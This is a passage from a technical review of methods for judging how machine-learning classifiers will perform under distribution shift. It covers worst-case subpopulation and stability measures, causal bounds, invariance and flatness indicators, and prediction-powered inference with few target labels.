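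When there are many kinds of case, many different mixes reach the threshold. The mix with the smallest divergence is an *exponential tilt*. It makes q(z) proportional to p(z) · e^(λμ(z)), with λ just large enough for the average loss to equal y. The tilt moves weight gradually towards cases with high losses, whereas the worst-case subpopulation keeps the worst cases and drops the rest.

Namkoong and colleagues argue that people find it easier to state a tolerable loss than a plausible number of nats. They compare their approach to an argument about smoking and lung cancer, in which researchers found the link credible because an unrecorded cause would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain it away. However, someone still has to judge whether a shift of 0.51 nats is likely, and few people could. It is much easier to judge whether half of the images are likely to be portable, so an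 evaluator should report the tilted mix as well as its divergence.

### The choice of what may shift decides the answer

Suppose the evaluator lets Z describe each single image and its label. A shift can then make exactly those images more common that the classifier gets wrong. Errors are 8% of the source, so reaching 20% takes only

0.2 log(0.2/0.08) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.92) = 0.07 nats,

about a seventh of the earlier figure. The worst-case accuracies change just as sharply.

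| Measure | Only the scanner mix may change | Single images may change in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst 10% | 65% | 20% |
| Accuracy on the worst 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the worst 25% | 83% | 68% |
| Shift needed for 15% error | 0.20 nats | 0.03 nats |
| Shift needed for 20% error | 0.51 nats | 0.07 nats |

Both columns use the same classifier and data. The figures on the right are safe in that any shift producing 20% error, including concept shift, must have a divergence of at least 0.07 nats, but they depend only on the classifier's 92% source accuracy. A second classifier with 92% accuracy would get the same figures even if it made its mistakes evenly on both types of scanner. When the loss records just right or wrong and everything can shift, both measures only restate source accuracy, so they cannot help an evaluator choose between equally accurate models.

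The figures on the left do distinguish the two classifiers, but they are valid only if accuracy on each type of scanner stays the same. Any choice of Z narrower than the whole case requires a similar assumption.

Letting too few variables shift can hide a weakness. In the warfarin data, Li and colleagues found that prediction error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either variable alone. An evaluator who let only age shift would average a combination with high error with others of the same age.

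### How to estimate the measures from labelled source data

With two types of scanner, the evaluator only has to count mistakes. When Z contains many variables, few source cases share the same values, so nobody observes μ(Z) directly. Li and colleagues estimate worst-case performance as follows:

1. Take labelled source data that played no part in training the model, and divide them into parts.
2. On all parts but one, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from Z.
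3. In the remaining part, select the share α of cases with the highest predicted loss, and average their predictions.
4. Add the average difference between actual and predicted loss in the selected cases.
5. Repeat with each part in turn, and average the results.

After step 4, the estimate is close to the actual average loss in the selected cases. If the second model selects the wrong cases, the estimate will tend to be too low, because the true worst group has the highest average loss of any group that size.

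The estimate also has sampling error, which grows as α shrinks. The worst 10% of 1,000 source images is 100 images. Even if the evaluator knew which images to select, an accuracy of 65% on them would have a 95% confidence interval of about nine points either way.

For stability, Namkoong and colleagues avoid searching through possible targets. If R₁ to R_n are the losses of the source cases, or estimates of μ(Z) for each, they compute

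max over λ of [λy − log((1/n) Σ e^(λRᵢ))].

This requires searching over a single number, λ. A high threshold needs much more data, because a few cases with large losses then determine the result. Suppose large losses become rarer at a roughly exponential rate. Up to a threshold of about twice the average loss, the error of the estimate shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so four times as many cases halve the error. At a threshold of four times the average loss, halving the error takes about 16 times as many cases. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no other estimator can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

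### Holding some variables fixed

A hospital may use more portable scanners because its patients are sicker, or because its staff have different habits. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) lets the evaluator separate these possibilities. The evaluator chooses which variables are *immutable*, meaning they must keep their source distribution, and which are *mutable*, meaning their frequencies may change among cases with the same immutable values. The method then looks for the subpopulation of a given size on which the model performs worst, considering only those whose mix of immutable values matches the source.

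For example, suppose that 20% of the source patients are severely ill, and that staff use portable scanners for 40% of them and 2.5% of the others, which gives the same 10% of portable images as before. Suppose also that the classifier's accuracy depends only on the scanner. If both scanner use and the mix of patients can change, accuracy on the worst 20% subpopulation is 80%. If the share of severely ill patients must stay at 20%, the worst subpopulation of that size has portable images for all of the severely ill patients and 12.5% of the others, or 30% overall, and accuracy is 86%. The classifier therefore meets the 85% requirement when only scanner use changes, but not under an equally large shift that also changes the mix of patients.

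Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same distinction with a real diagnostic model. The ages in the worst 60% of the sample differed substantially from those in the full sample when patient features could change freely, but matched them when only doctors' ordering of tests could change.

The method can also describe the effect of a new policy, such as a rule about when to order a test, but only if the immutable variables account for every cause shared by the mutable variable and the variables it affects. In the scanner example, if severity were not recorded, low accuracy on portable images might be due to severe illness rather than the scanner. Using portable scanners for healthier patients might then do little harm to accuracy.

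Li and colleagues argue that the estimator Subbaswamy and colleagues use does not properly correct for errors in the cut-off between the worst cases and the rest, and that the accompanying proof is wrong. The first objection may be too strong. The formula for worst-case loss reaches its minimum at the correct cut-off, so a small error in the cut-off should have little effect on the estimate. Either way, the dispute is about the estimate's precision, not the value of holding variables fixed.

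### Moving inputs as well as reweighting them

Changing the frequency of source images, as importance weighting does, can't produce an image unlike any in the source, such as one from a noisier detector. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, define a stability measure that allows both kinds of change. Moving a case from x to x′ and changing its weight from 1 to w costs

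θ₁ · w · ‖x′ − x‖² + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1).

The weights must average 1. Stability is the lowest average cost of a shift that raises the weighted loss to the threshold. If θ₁ is infinite, inputs cannot move and the measure reduces to that of Namkoong and colleagues. If θ₂ is infinite, inputs can move but the weights cannot change.

Reweighting single images only restates a classifier's accuracy, but allowing inputs to move also measures how close its correct cases are to errors. Moving a correctly classified case to the nearest input that would cause an error counts as a shift of θ₁ times the squared distance, which is 0.25θ₁ at a distance of 0.5 and 4θ₁ at a distance of 2. Of two classifiers with 92% accuracy, the one that gets more cases right by a narrow margin will therefore be less stable. The calculation assumes that moving an input leaves its correct label unchanged.

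The evaluator must also decide how heavily to penalise movement relative to reweighting, and this choice can change which model is rated most stable. Blanchet and colleagues trained neural networks on census data from California to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Adversarial training, which alters the training inputs to make them harder, produced the most stable network when the measure penalised movement lightly. When it penalised reweighting lightly, the most stable network came from tilted training, which gives more weight to cases with high losses. Both networks were much more stable than one with plain training. That result supports the measure only weakly, because each method trains a network against nearly the same kind of change that the measure then applies.

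They also allowed only one feature to move at a time. The income predictions were especially sensitive to the feature that marks a person as American Indian. The network was 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate on the racial group where it did worst, and adversarial training on that one feature greatly improved accuracy for that group. The measure thus helped identify a real weakness that was not visible in the average accuracy. But these accuracies also come from Californian data, so they do not test whether the measure predicts performance elsewhere.

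### Bounds from a causal diagram

Any particular size for the shift is hard to justify, and *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) avoids choosing one. The evaluator has data from one or more sources and draws a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. The evaluator then marks each variable whose mechanism, the process that determines its value from its causes, may differ between a source and the target. Only the marked mechanisms may change, and they may change in any way. *Partial transportability* is the problem of finding the highest error the classifier could have in any target that fits both the diagram and the source data.

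If the evaluator in the scanner example marks only the choice of scanner as open to change, the mix of scanner types can change in any way, but accuracy within each type stays the same. The bound on error is then 35%, reached at a hospital with only portable images. If the evaluator also marks the mechanism that produces portable images, the classifier could be wrong on all of them, and the bound rises to 100%, which makes it useless.

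Using several sources can tighten the bound, because the target may share one mechanism with one source and a different mechanism with another. In an artificial example with two such sources, a classifier had errors of about 11% and 6% in the sources, and its worst possible error in the target was 18%.

A classifier that uses only the causes of the label is not always the safest, as a second artificial example shows. The diagram allowed the mechanism of one feature to change. A classifier that relied on this feature erred on at most 4% of cases in either source, but on 49% in one target and about 90% in the worst target that the diagram allowed. A classifier that used only direct causes of the label erred on 20% of cases everywhere. The best of the three used an effect of the label whose mechanism could not change, and its worst-case error was about 5%.

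Jalaldoust and colleagues also applied the method to Colored MNIST, using two sources in which colour matched the label in 90% and 80% of cases. If the relationship between colour and label can change in the target, the worst-case error was about 95% for plain training, 65% for invariant risk minimisation and 25% for a classifier trained on grey images. High accuracy on both sources therefore did not guarantee low error on the target.

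For data as complex as images, they use neural networks to search for the worst target. Their guarantee assumes unlimited source data and a search that finds the true maximum, so an incomplete search can make the bound too low. The target's error can also exceed the bound if the evaluator fails to mark a mechanism that changes on the diagram.

### What can go wrong?

Source data can't show how a model performs on groups missing from them. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where some events happen that never occur in an emergency department. Similarly, if the new hospital's portable machines are a different make and this lowers accuracy there to 77%, as in the earlier example, the 83% for the worst 25% of the source data is too optimistic, even though the scanner mix is the same.

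Stability can be especially misleading here. No mix of the two types of scanner raises the error above 35%, so the classifier's stability at a threshold of 40% error is infinite, but this result covers only reweightings of those two types. The KL divergence is also infinite for any target that contains kinds of case absent from the source, however few. Namkoong and colleagues consider this restriction minor in practice because they apply the measure to losses, which often range widely even in the source.

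Concept shift causes a similar problem. A new definition of pneumonia is a shift of zero nats by the scanner measure, no matter how much it lowers accuracy.

Worst-case estimates can also be too pessimistic. Li and colleagues compared four ways of predicting warfarin doses, allowing the distribution of every recorded patient feature to shift. All four models deteriorated badly, with losses on the worst 5% of patients up to six times the average. This may be partly because some patients' doses are hard for any model to predict. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that the best achievable performance can differ between groups of patients, which makes it hard to define a worst case worth guarding against. In the same study, no method for improving performance on the worst groups consistently beat ordinary training.

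Comparing models can still be useful when their absolute scores are too pessimistic. In the warfarin test, linear regression did about as well as the more complex models on subpopulations of every size down to 5%. That removes one reason to prefer a complex model, but it does not make linear regression safe for the worst-served patients.

Finally, there may be no way to justify the size of shift that the evaluator chooses. Past variation offers some guidance. If the portable share had changed from 10% to 15% between two earlier years, the divergence would be about 0.01 nats, far less than the 0.20 nats that would lower the classifier's accuracy below 85%. This would be reassuring for the same hospitals next year, but of little help for the new hospital, which is 0.31 nats away.

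### Do the measures agree with later performance?

The most direct evidence comes from models that researchers assessed on early data and then tested on later data. Li and colleagues did this with satellite images of 62 types of land use from Koh and colleagues' collection. They compared four networks' worst-case loss on images from 2013 or earlier, allowing the distribution of recorded details such as place and cloud cover to shift. Three networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth, which had CLIP pretraining on captioned images, had by far the lowest worst-case loss. The table shows how the networks performed on images from 2016 to 2018. A lower loss is better, and Africa was the region with the lowest accuracy.

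| Network | Source accuracy | Source loss | Later accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet, plain training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant risk minimisation | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

A developer who chose by average source loss would have picked the network with the lowest later accuracy, while one who chose by worst-case loss would have picked the best network by every later measure. But this is one success with four networks, and Li and colleagues included the CLIP-based one because earlier work had shown it to be robust, including on these satellite images. The test therefore doesn't show that worst-case loss can identify a robust model that nobody suspected was robust.

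Namkoong and colleagues tested the stability measure on rules for scheduling jobs in a queue. A simple rule had a slightly higher average cost than a policy learned by a neural network (1,904 against 1,869) but slightly higher stability (0.236 against 0.225). The simple rule was more robust in five simulated shifts, such as a sudden surge in arrivals. But the researchers chose these shifts, and theory already suggested that the simple rule would cope well with heavy demand.

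Their second test used real changes over time. They trained three models on an American health survey from 2015 to predict whether a low-income person had recently visited a doctor's office. The models had nearly equal test errors, at 14.9% for LightGBM (a method that combines many decision trees), 15.0% for logistic regression and 15.3% for a random forest. They then measured stability at a threshold of 44% error, allowing only the distribution of a few core variables, such as health and employment, to shift. LightGBM scored lowest at 0.64, followed by the random forest at 0.71 and logistic regression at 0.97.

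In the survey's later years, up to 2018, LightGBM's performance fell substantially while the other two models held up. LightGBM had relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed greatly over time. The measure had correctly identified LightGBM as the weakest of the three at every error threshold from 28% to 50%.

The sizes of the gaps were much less informative. LightGBM and the random forest differed by only 0.07 in stability, but their performance diverged clearly in later years. The random forest and logistic regression differed by 0.26 and performed about equally well. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. An evaluator could reasonably treat LightGBM's low score as a reason to examine which variables it relies on, but could not have predicted from the three scores how much accuracy each model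 would lose.

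## Do invariance and flatness indicate how a model will perform under shift?

A developer with data from several years or hospitals can look for weaknesses like LightGBM's reliance on home visits by checking whether each relationship between input and label holds in every year or hospital. A model that relies only on relationships that hold throughout is *invariant*. Researchers have also linked performance under shift to *flatness*, which developers can measure without grouping the data. A network is flat if small changes to its weights barely raise its loss on the source data.

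### What is an invariant prediction rule?

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) defines an *environment* as a set of data collected under its own conditions, such as one hospital's X-rays. It splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a predictor w, which turns the features into an answer. The model is invariant if its w is the best possible predictor for those features in every environment. For the usual losses, this means cases with the same features have the same average label in every environment.

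They illustrate this with three equations, which Yu and colleagues repeat in their survey:

- X₁ = normal noise with standard deviation σ
- Y = X₁ + normal noise with standard deviation σ
- X₂ = Y + normal noise with standard deviation 1

The label Y is a number here, X₁ is its cause and X₂ is its effect. The noise scale σ differs between environments. The best line for predicting Y from X₁ has a slope of 1 whatever σ is. The best line for predicting Y from X₂ has the slope

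2σ² / (2σ² + 1),

which is 0.67 when σ = 1 and 0.89 when σ = 2. Comparing the two environments therefore reveals that the relationship with X₂ is unstable.

Ordinary training uses X₂ anyway. With equal amounts of data from both environments, the linear rule with the lowest error is 0.29X₁ + 0.71X₂. Its mean squared error on the source is 0.71, compared with 2.5 for the invariant rule, which uses X₁ as its prediction. But in a target where σ = 1 and X₂ = −Y + noise, the first rule has an error of 5.5, compared with 1 for the invariant rule. The invariant rule is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects such a reversal, but not for one who expects the target to resemble the source, where its error would be 3.5 times as large.

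### The penalty of invariant risk minimisation

To apply the definition directly, an evaluator would have to find the best predictor w for each environment and compare them. Arjovsky and colleagues use a simpler test. They multiply the model's output by a number w, set w to 1, and calculate how fast the average loss R^e in environment e would change if w changed. The penalty is

Σ_e (dR^e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)².

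Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to minimise its total source loss plus a multiple of a penalty. If the penalty is zero, making the model's output slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in any environment. Yu and colleagues point out that an evaluator can also use such penalties to check whether a trained model is invariant.

In the example, the rule 0.8X₂ is a compromise between the two slopes. With squared-error loss, the derivative is 0.64 when σ = 1, where the rule is too steep, and −1.28 when σ = 2, where it is too shallow. The penalty is 0.64² + 1.28² = 2.05. For the rule X₁, both derivatives are zero, so the penalty is zero.

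Comparing the best-fitting weights from each environment would give a result that depends on the scale of the features. If a representation shrinks X₂ by a factor of 1,000, the best weight for it becomes 1,000 times larger, and so does the difference in that weight between environments. The model would therefore look least invariant when it had almost stopped using X₂.

For a classifier, multiplying the raw outputs by w is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/w. This links invariance to calibration, because a penalty of zero means that temperature scaling would leave the model unchanged in every environment.

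### Choosing a model by its invariance

The survey describes Calibration Loss Over Environments, a selection criterion by Wald and colleagues (2021) that develops this link. Suppose a classifier gives many X-rays a pneumonia probability of 80%, half from each of two hospitals. If 90% of these patients have pneumonia at the first hospital and 70% at the second, the classifier is calibrated on the pooled data but not at either hospital. If 80% have pneumonia at both hospitals, and every other probability the classifier gives also matches the pneumonia rate at each hospital, then cases with the same output have the same average label at both. This is the earlier definition of invariance, with the classifier's output as the only feature.

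Ye and colleagues (2021) propose another criterion, which measures how much a model's learned representation varies between environments. Such variation is not always a fault. In the three-equation example, the spread of X₁ doubles from one environment to the other, but its relationship to the label stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore warn that methods that force features to have the same distribution in every environment may enforce the wrong kind of invariance.

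Criteria based on a stable relationship between features and label can also reject a good model under label shift. In the earlier outbreak example, a cough became much stronger evidence of the disease, so a model that diagnoses from the cough can't be calibrated both before and during the outbreak without adjustment. An evaluator should check whether disease frequency differs between source hospitals before taking a high penalty as a sign of a spurious correlation.

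### When does a penalty of zero mislead?

A model that ignores its inputs can have a penalty of zero. In the three-equation example, a model that always predicts 0 is perfectly invariant but useless. The penalty is therefore meaningful only alongside source accuracy.

A network can also get a penalty near zero by fitting the training data very closely. If a two-class network gives the right answer with a raw output of 10 on every training image, its confidence is over 99.99%, and the derivative in each environment is only about 0.0005, whichever features it uses. The evaluator should compute the penalty on held-out source data, where the network makes mistakes.

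Shortcuts that work equally well in every environment are a more serious problem. If σ is 1 in both environments of the example, the rule 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ has a penalty of zero and half the error of the invariant rule, so the source data would give no reason to reject it. Similarly, if the sickest patients are equally likely to have portable X-rays at every source hospital, a classifier could use signs of a portable scanner as evidence of pneumonia and still pass the test.

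Having too few environments is another problem, because each one adds only one equation that a linear rule must satisfy to have zero penalty. According to Arjovsky and colleagues' analysis, with 100 features and two environments, the rules with zero penalty would generally form a set with at least 98 dimensions. Many of these rules could use spurious features. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that the main guarantee that an IRM solution stays invariant in new environments applies to linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

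Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that this diversity matters more than the number of environments. They study linear models with normally distributed data and define a separation γ, which measures how far the average value of a spurious feature differs between environments among cases with the same invariant features. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant features. In one setting, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. Two hospitals with very different practices may therefore be more informative than ten similar ones. A large γ is not sufficient, however, because one spurious feature may vary greatly while another hardly varies.

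Zhou and colleagues also propose a simple check of how diverse the environments are, which is to calculate each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and note the range. In the three-equation example, the correlation for X₁ is 0.71 in both environments, while for X₂ it is 0.82 in one and 0.94 in the other. If the range is small for nearly every feature, the environments may be too alike for a low penalty to mean much.

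This may help explain the mixed results of methods that train for invariance. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization In Clinical Settings* compared eight methods for learning relationships that hold across environments. On real medical images, these methods did not perform significantly better on OOD data than plain training, but they did in some of the realistic confounding scenarios that the researchers created. Evaluators thus have more reason to look at invariance when they suspect that the source data contain a shortcut whose strength varies.

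### Flat and sharp minima

Training adjusts a network's weights θ until the loss L on the source data reaches a low point, or minimum. The most widely used measure of *sharpness*, the opposite of flatness, is the largest rise in loss within a small distance ρ of those weights:

max over θ′ within ρ of θ of L(θ′) − L(θ).

If a network has a single weight θ and its loss is 0.1 + 2(θ − 3)², moving θ by 0.1 from its best value of 3 raises the loss by 0.02. If the 2 were a 50, the same move would raise the loss by 0.5, so the minimum would be sharper.

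The usual argument for flat minima is that a change in the data moves the loss surface slightly, so weights at the bottom of a wide valley would still have a low loss, while weights in a narrow one might not. This treats a change in the data as if it were a small change in the weights, but the loss surface may change far more than that if a spurious correlation reverses at a new hospital. Sharpness on source data also can't guarantee a low target error by itself, because it doesn't depend on the target labels.

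The survey reports encouraging results from SWAD, a method by Cha and colleagues that averages a network's weights over every training step from the start of overfitting to the end of training. Cha and colleagues measured sharpness and confirmed that the averaging made networks flatter. In work on a similar method, validation performance correlated more stably with OOD performance for averaged networks than for single networks. Developers can use that result to choose a model even if flatness does not explain it.

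Flatness may not explain why SWAD, a weight-averaging method, performs well on out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to reduce sharpness directly, did not outperform SWAD on these tasks, and combining the two made the results worse. According to the survey, Rame and colleagues also found flaws in SWAD's theoretical link between flatness and OOD error, and gave a different analysis of why weight averaging works.

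Researchers still use flatness to design training methods. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) combines SAM with a schedule based on the difficulty of examples, and reports a notable improvement on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs. This is evidence that the training method works, but it does not show that evaluators can rank trained models by flatness.

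*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites a finding that models with the same pretraining loss performed differently on later tasks, and that flatness correlated with this performance more strongly than pretraining loss did. This finding is closer to what an evaluator needs, but it concerns performance after transfer to new tasks, not performance on shifted data for the original task.

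The theory linking flatness to generalisation is uncertain even without a shift. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalise poorly to new source data in a class of problems with simple, bowl-shaped losses. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that a bound covering every minimum below a given sharpness guarantees nothing if that sharpness is set too high.

### Sharpness can change while the function stays the same

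*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) recounts a basic objection raised in 2017 by Dinh and colleagues, who showed that different weights in the same network architecture can represent the same function yet have arbitrarily different values on common sharpness measures.

A network with two weights, u and v, demonstrates this. It multiplies a positive input by u and then by v, so its output depends only on the product uv. For a single example with input 1 and label 1, the squared error is (uv − 1)². The weights u = 1, v = 1 and the weights u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same output for every input. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 raises the loss by at most 0.02 from the first pair and by at most 1.0 from the second. The second network looks nearly 50 times as sharp, but it would make exactly the same predictions as the first on any target distribution.

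*Adaptive sharpness* avoids this problem by allowing each weight to change in proportion to its size. If u and v can each change by 10%, their largest possible product is 1.21 and the loss rises by 0.044 in both networks.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, multiplying its raw outputs by a constant greater than 1 lowers both its loss and its sharpness without changing any of its predictions. Researchers can prevent this by rescaling the outputs to a standard size before measuring sharpness.

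### Do flatter networks do better on shifted data?

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness with and without this rescaling. They considered a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest models do well even if some sharp ones do too. They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs whose order is the same by sharpness and by test error minus the share whose order is reversed.

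They first examined 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. Without rescaling, the flattest models tended to have the largest errors on both ordinary test images and shifted ones such as sketches. With rescaling, sharpness mainly separated models trained with two regularisation techniques from those trained without them, and this division did not match the differences in error.

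The second test used 72 versions of a CLIP model, all but one further trained on ImageNet with different settings. On three shifted test sets, flatter models consistently performed worse. The learning rate probably explains this. Higher rates tended to produce flatter models, but they also altered the features the model had learned from its much larger pretraining data, and those features were more robust to shift.

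The third test used 50 language models that differed only in the random choices made during training on a sentence-comparison task. They had almost the same accuracy on source data, but their error on one kind of shifted sentence ranged from 45% to 95%, so an indicator that could separate them would have been especially valuable. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, so sharpness ordered at most 52% of pairs of models correctly.

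These networks are larger than those in earlier studies that supported flatness, and most had not fitted their training data perfectly. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same augmentation, flatter ones had lower test error, but across the different kinds of augmentation, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another. The pattern was even less clear for corrupted images. None of these tests supported either hypothesis.

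They also show why a better formula may not solve the problem. In a simple network equivalent to a linear model, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of that model's absolute weights, and another equals the largest absolute weight. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum and maximum of 1, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have a sum of 2 and a maximum of 0.5, so the first model is flatter by the sum and the second is flatter by the maximum. The sum is the better guide if only a few features affect the label, and the maximum is better if many do. An evaluator would need to know which is true of the data before choosing a measure.

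Later work has added to these doubts. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, 2025) found that regularised networks often ended up in sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation, calibration and robustness. This happened even when the networks were trained with SAM. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning* (2025) found that one sharpness measure had rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.80 with the gap between training and validation error, depending on the training set-up. Those correlations were measured only on source data, so they do not show that the measure would predict performance on shifted data.

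### Large comparisons of indicators

An indicator that works on average may still fail for the comparison an evaluator wants to make. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 measures, including several based on flatness, in 1.6 million comparisons between pairs of networks. The networks in each pair differed in one respect, such as depth, learning rate or the amount of training data. The study repeated each comparison with different random seeds and recorded how often each measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger gap between training and test error.

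Every measure was wrong for all the seeds in at least one comparison, although some did well on average. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but the effects of changing depth and width were much harder to predict. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so this study does not measure performance under shift. But it shows that a good average correlation is not enough to trust an indicator with a new kind of change.

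In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab studied shifted data directly, using 12,000 networks trained on rotated digits and two collections of images. Source accuracy helped predict target accuracy, but networks with the same source accuracy varied considerably on the target. Measures related to the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a network's predictions are to its weights, were among the better predictors. However, the study allowed measures to use unlabelled target images, so its results do not show how well measures computed from source data alone would predict performance. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the sharpness measure in the study did not correlate well with out-of-distribution performance.

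The broadest comparison is by Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They trained over 31,000 networks on further datasets, starting from nine image architectures pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on 172 pairs of source and target datasets. For each pair, they calculated the rank correlation between each indicator and target error, then averaged the correlations so that each task had equal weight. Source error had the highest average correlation of any indicator measured on source data, at 0.49, compared with 0.44 for error on artificially corrupted source images.

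Networks with low source error also tend to do well on corrupted images, so the second score might only reflect the first. To check this, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy, then tested whether each indicator could explain the deviations from it. For example, if the line predicts 83% for a network that scores 86%, a useful indicator should rate that network above others with the same source accuracy. On this test, the score for corrupted images fell from 0.44 to 0.01.

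Their measure of invariance did not predict target error in general. Better invariance went with higher target accuracy on wildlife photographs but lower accuracy on satellite images. Each network had only one source dataset, so the researchers used an algorithm to infer groups within it, which is a weaker test of invariance than using known environments. They also tested the idea behind Wald and colleagues' criterion, calibration on several shifted datasets, and found that better calibration went with lower target error on some tasks and higher error on others. They did not test flatness.

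### Does either property add anything to source accuracy?

The evidence does not justify using flatness to choose between models. Flatness did not distinguish between the language models with equal source accuracy, and among the CLIP models, the flatter ones did worse under shift. A developer may still benefit from using SWAD or SAM, but should judge the resulting model by its accuracy.

Invariance is a more useful indicator than flatness, but only in a narrow way. A high invariance penalty on held-out data can show that a model relies on a relationship that already differs between source environments, which can't be seen from its average accuracy. If that relationship is likely to change further, class frequencies are stable, and two classifiers have similar source accuracy, it is reasonable to prefer the one with the lower penalty. A low penalty is weak evidence of robustness, because the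 model may still rely on a shortcut that all the source environments share.

When a developer has several labelled environments, testing the model on one it has not seen is more informative than measuring its invariance or flatness. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task was the best predictor of target accuracy, and that it added considerable information beyond source accuracy. Cross-validation over domains gave poor results in DomainBed, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retrained the model after that check, whereas Wenzel and colleagues tested the same networks whose target accuracy they wanted to predict. A developer with X-rays from five hospitals could follow Wenzel and colleagues' approach by training the candidate classifiers on data from four and comparing them on the fifth. The comparison would apply to those classifiers, but not necessarily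 to versions retrained on all five.

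## What do a few labels, or late labels, add?

An evaluator can often get some target labels, but too few for a precise test. Suppose the new hospital in the scanner example can supply 10,000 X-rays and pay radiologists to label 100 of them. If the classifier's true accuracy there is 83%, an estimate from the 100 labels has a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95% interval from about 76% to 90%. That is too wide to tell whether the classifier meets the 85% requirement. ATC, the method that counts confident answers, can use all 10,000 images, but in the earlier example it estimated 91%, eight points too high.

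### Correcting a cheap guess

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of evidence. For each image, let C be 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let g be a guess of C that needs no label, such as the classifier's confidence, or ATC's verdict of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. With N unlabelled images and a random sample of n labelled ones,

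estimated accuracy = average of g over the N images − average of (g − C) over the n images.

Suppose ATC estimates 91% accuracy on the 10,000 images. Of the 100 labelled images, 90 score above the threshold, so ATC's estimate for them is 90%, but the classifier gets 81 right. The estimate is nine points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 91 − 9 = 82%.

The variance of this estimate is

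Var(g − C)/n + Var(g)/N.

The labels are now needed only to estimate the error of the guess. With labels alone, the variance is Var(C)/n, where Var(C) = 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141. If the guess explains half of Var(C) and N is large, the standard error falls from 3.8 points to 2.7, the same as with about 200 labels and no guess.

Halving the variance requires a good guess about which images the classifier gets right. For example, a guess based on scanner type, which predicts 95% accuracy on images from fixed scanners and 65% on those from portable ones, removes only 15% of the variance, and the standard error is still 3.5 points. To nearly halve the variance, a guess would have to separate the images into two groups: a quarter on which the classifier was right only 38% of the time, and the rest, on which it was right 98% of the time.

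Angelopoulos and colleagues measured the saving in labels on six scientific problems by randomly hiding most of the labels in existing datasets. Their method needed 189 labelled images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 when using labels alone. For a question about gene expression, the numbers were 764 and 900. Across the six problems, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%. When they treated the predictions as true labels, the resulting intervals missed the true value.

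Difference of confidences (DoC) uses the same sum as prediction-powered inference, but it measures the guess's average error on labelled source images rather than on labelled images from the new hospital.

### A poor guess and a poor sample

A poor guess makes the basic estimate less precise but does not bias it. If ATC's verdicts were independent of whether the classifier is right, Var(g − C) would be 0.082 + 0.141 = 0.223, and the standard error would rise to 4.7 points. The 100 labels would then give only as much precision as 63 labels used without ATC, but the estimates would still centre on 83%.

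Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference*, simulated a similar case with 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. They estimated how strongly one variable depends on another, using predictions that captured the relationship poorly. Prediction-powered inference gave wider intervals on average (0.276) than labels alone (0.203), and both methods were practically unbiased. Estimates from uncorrected predictions were off by 0.495 on average when the true effect was zero, and their intervals never contained the true value.

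A later version, PPI++, multiplies the guess by a weight in both averages. A weight of 1 gives the basic estimator, and a weight of 0 removes the guess. PPI++ sets the weight from the data to make the variance small. In this simulation its intervals were 0.202 wide, so the poor predictions did no harm. This version is the better choice when an evaluator is unsure of the guess.

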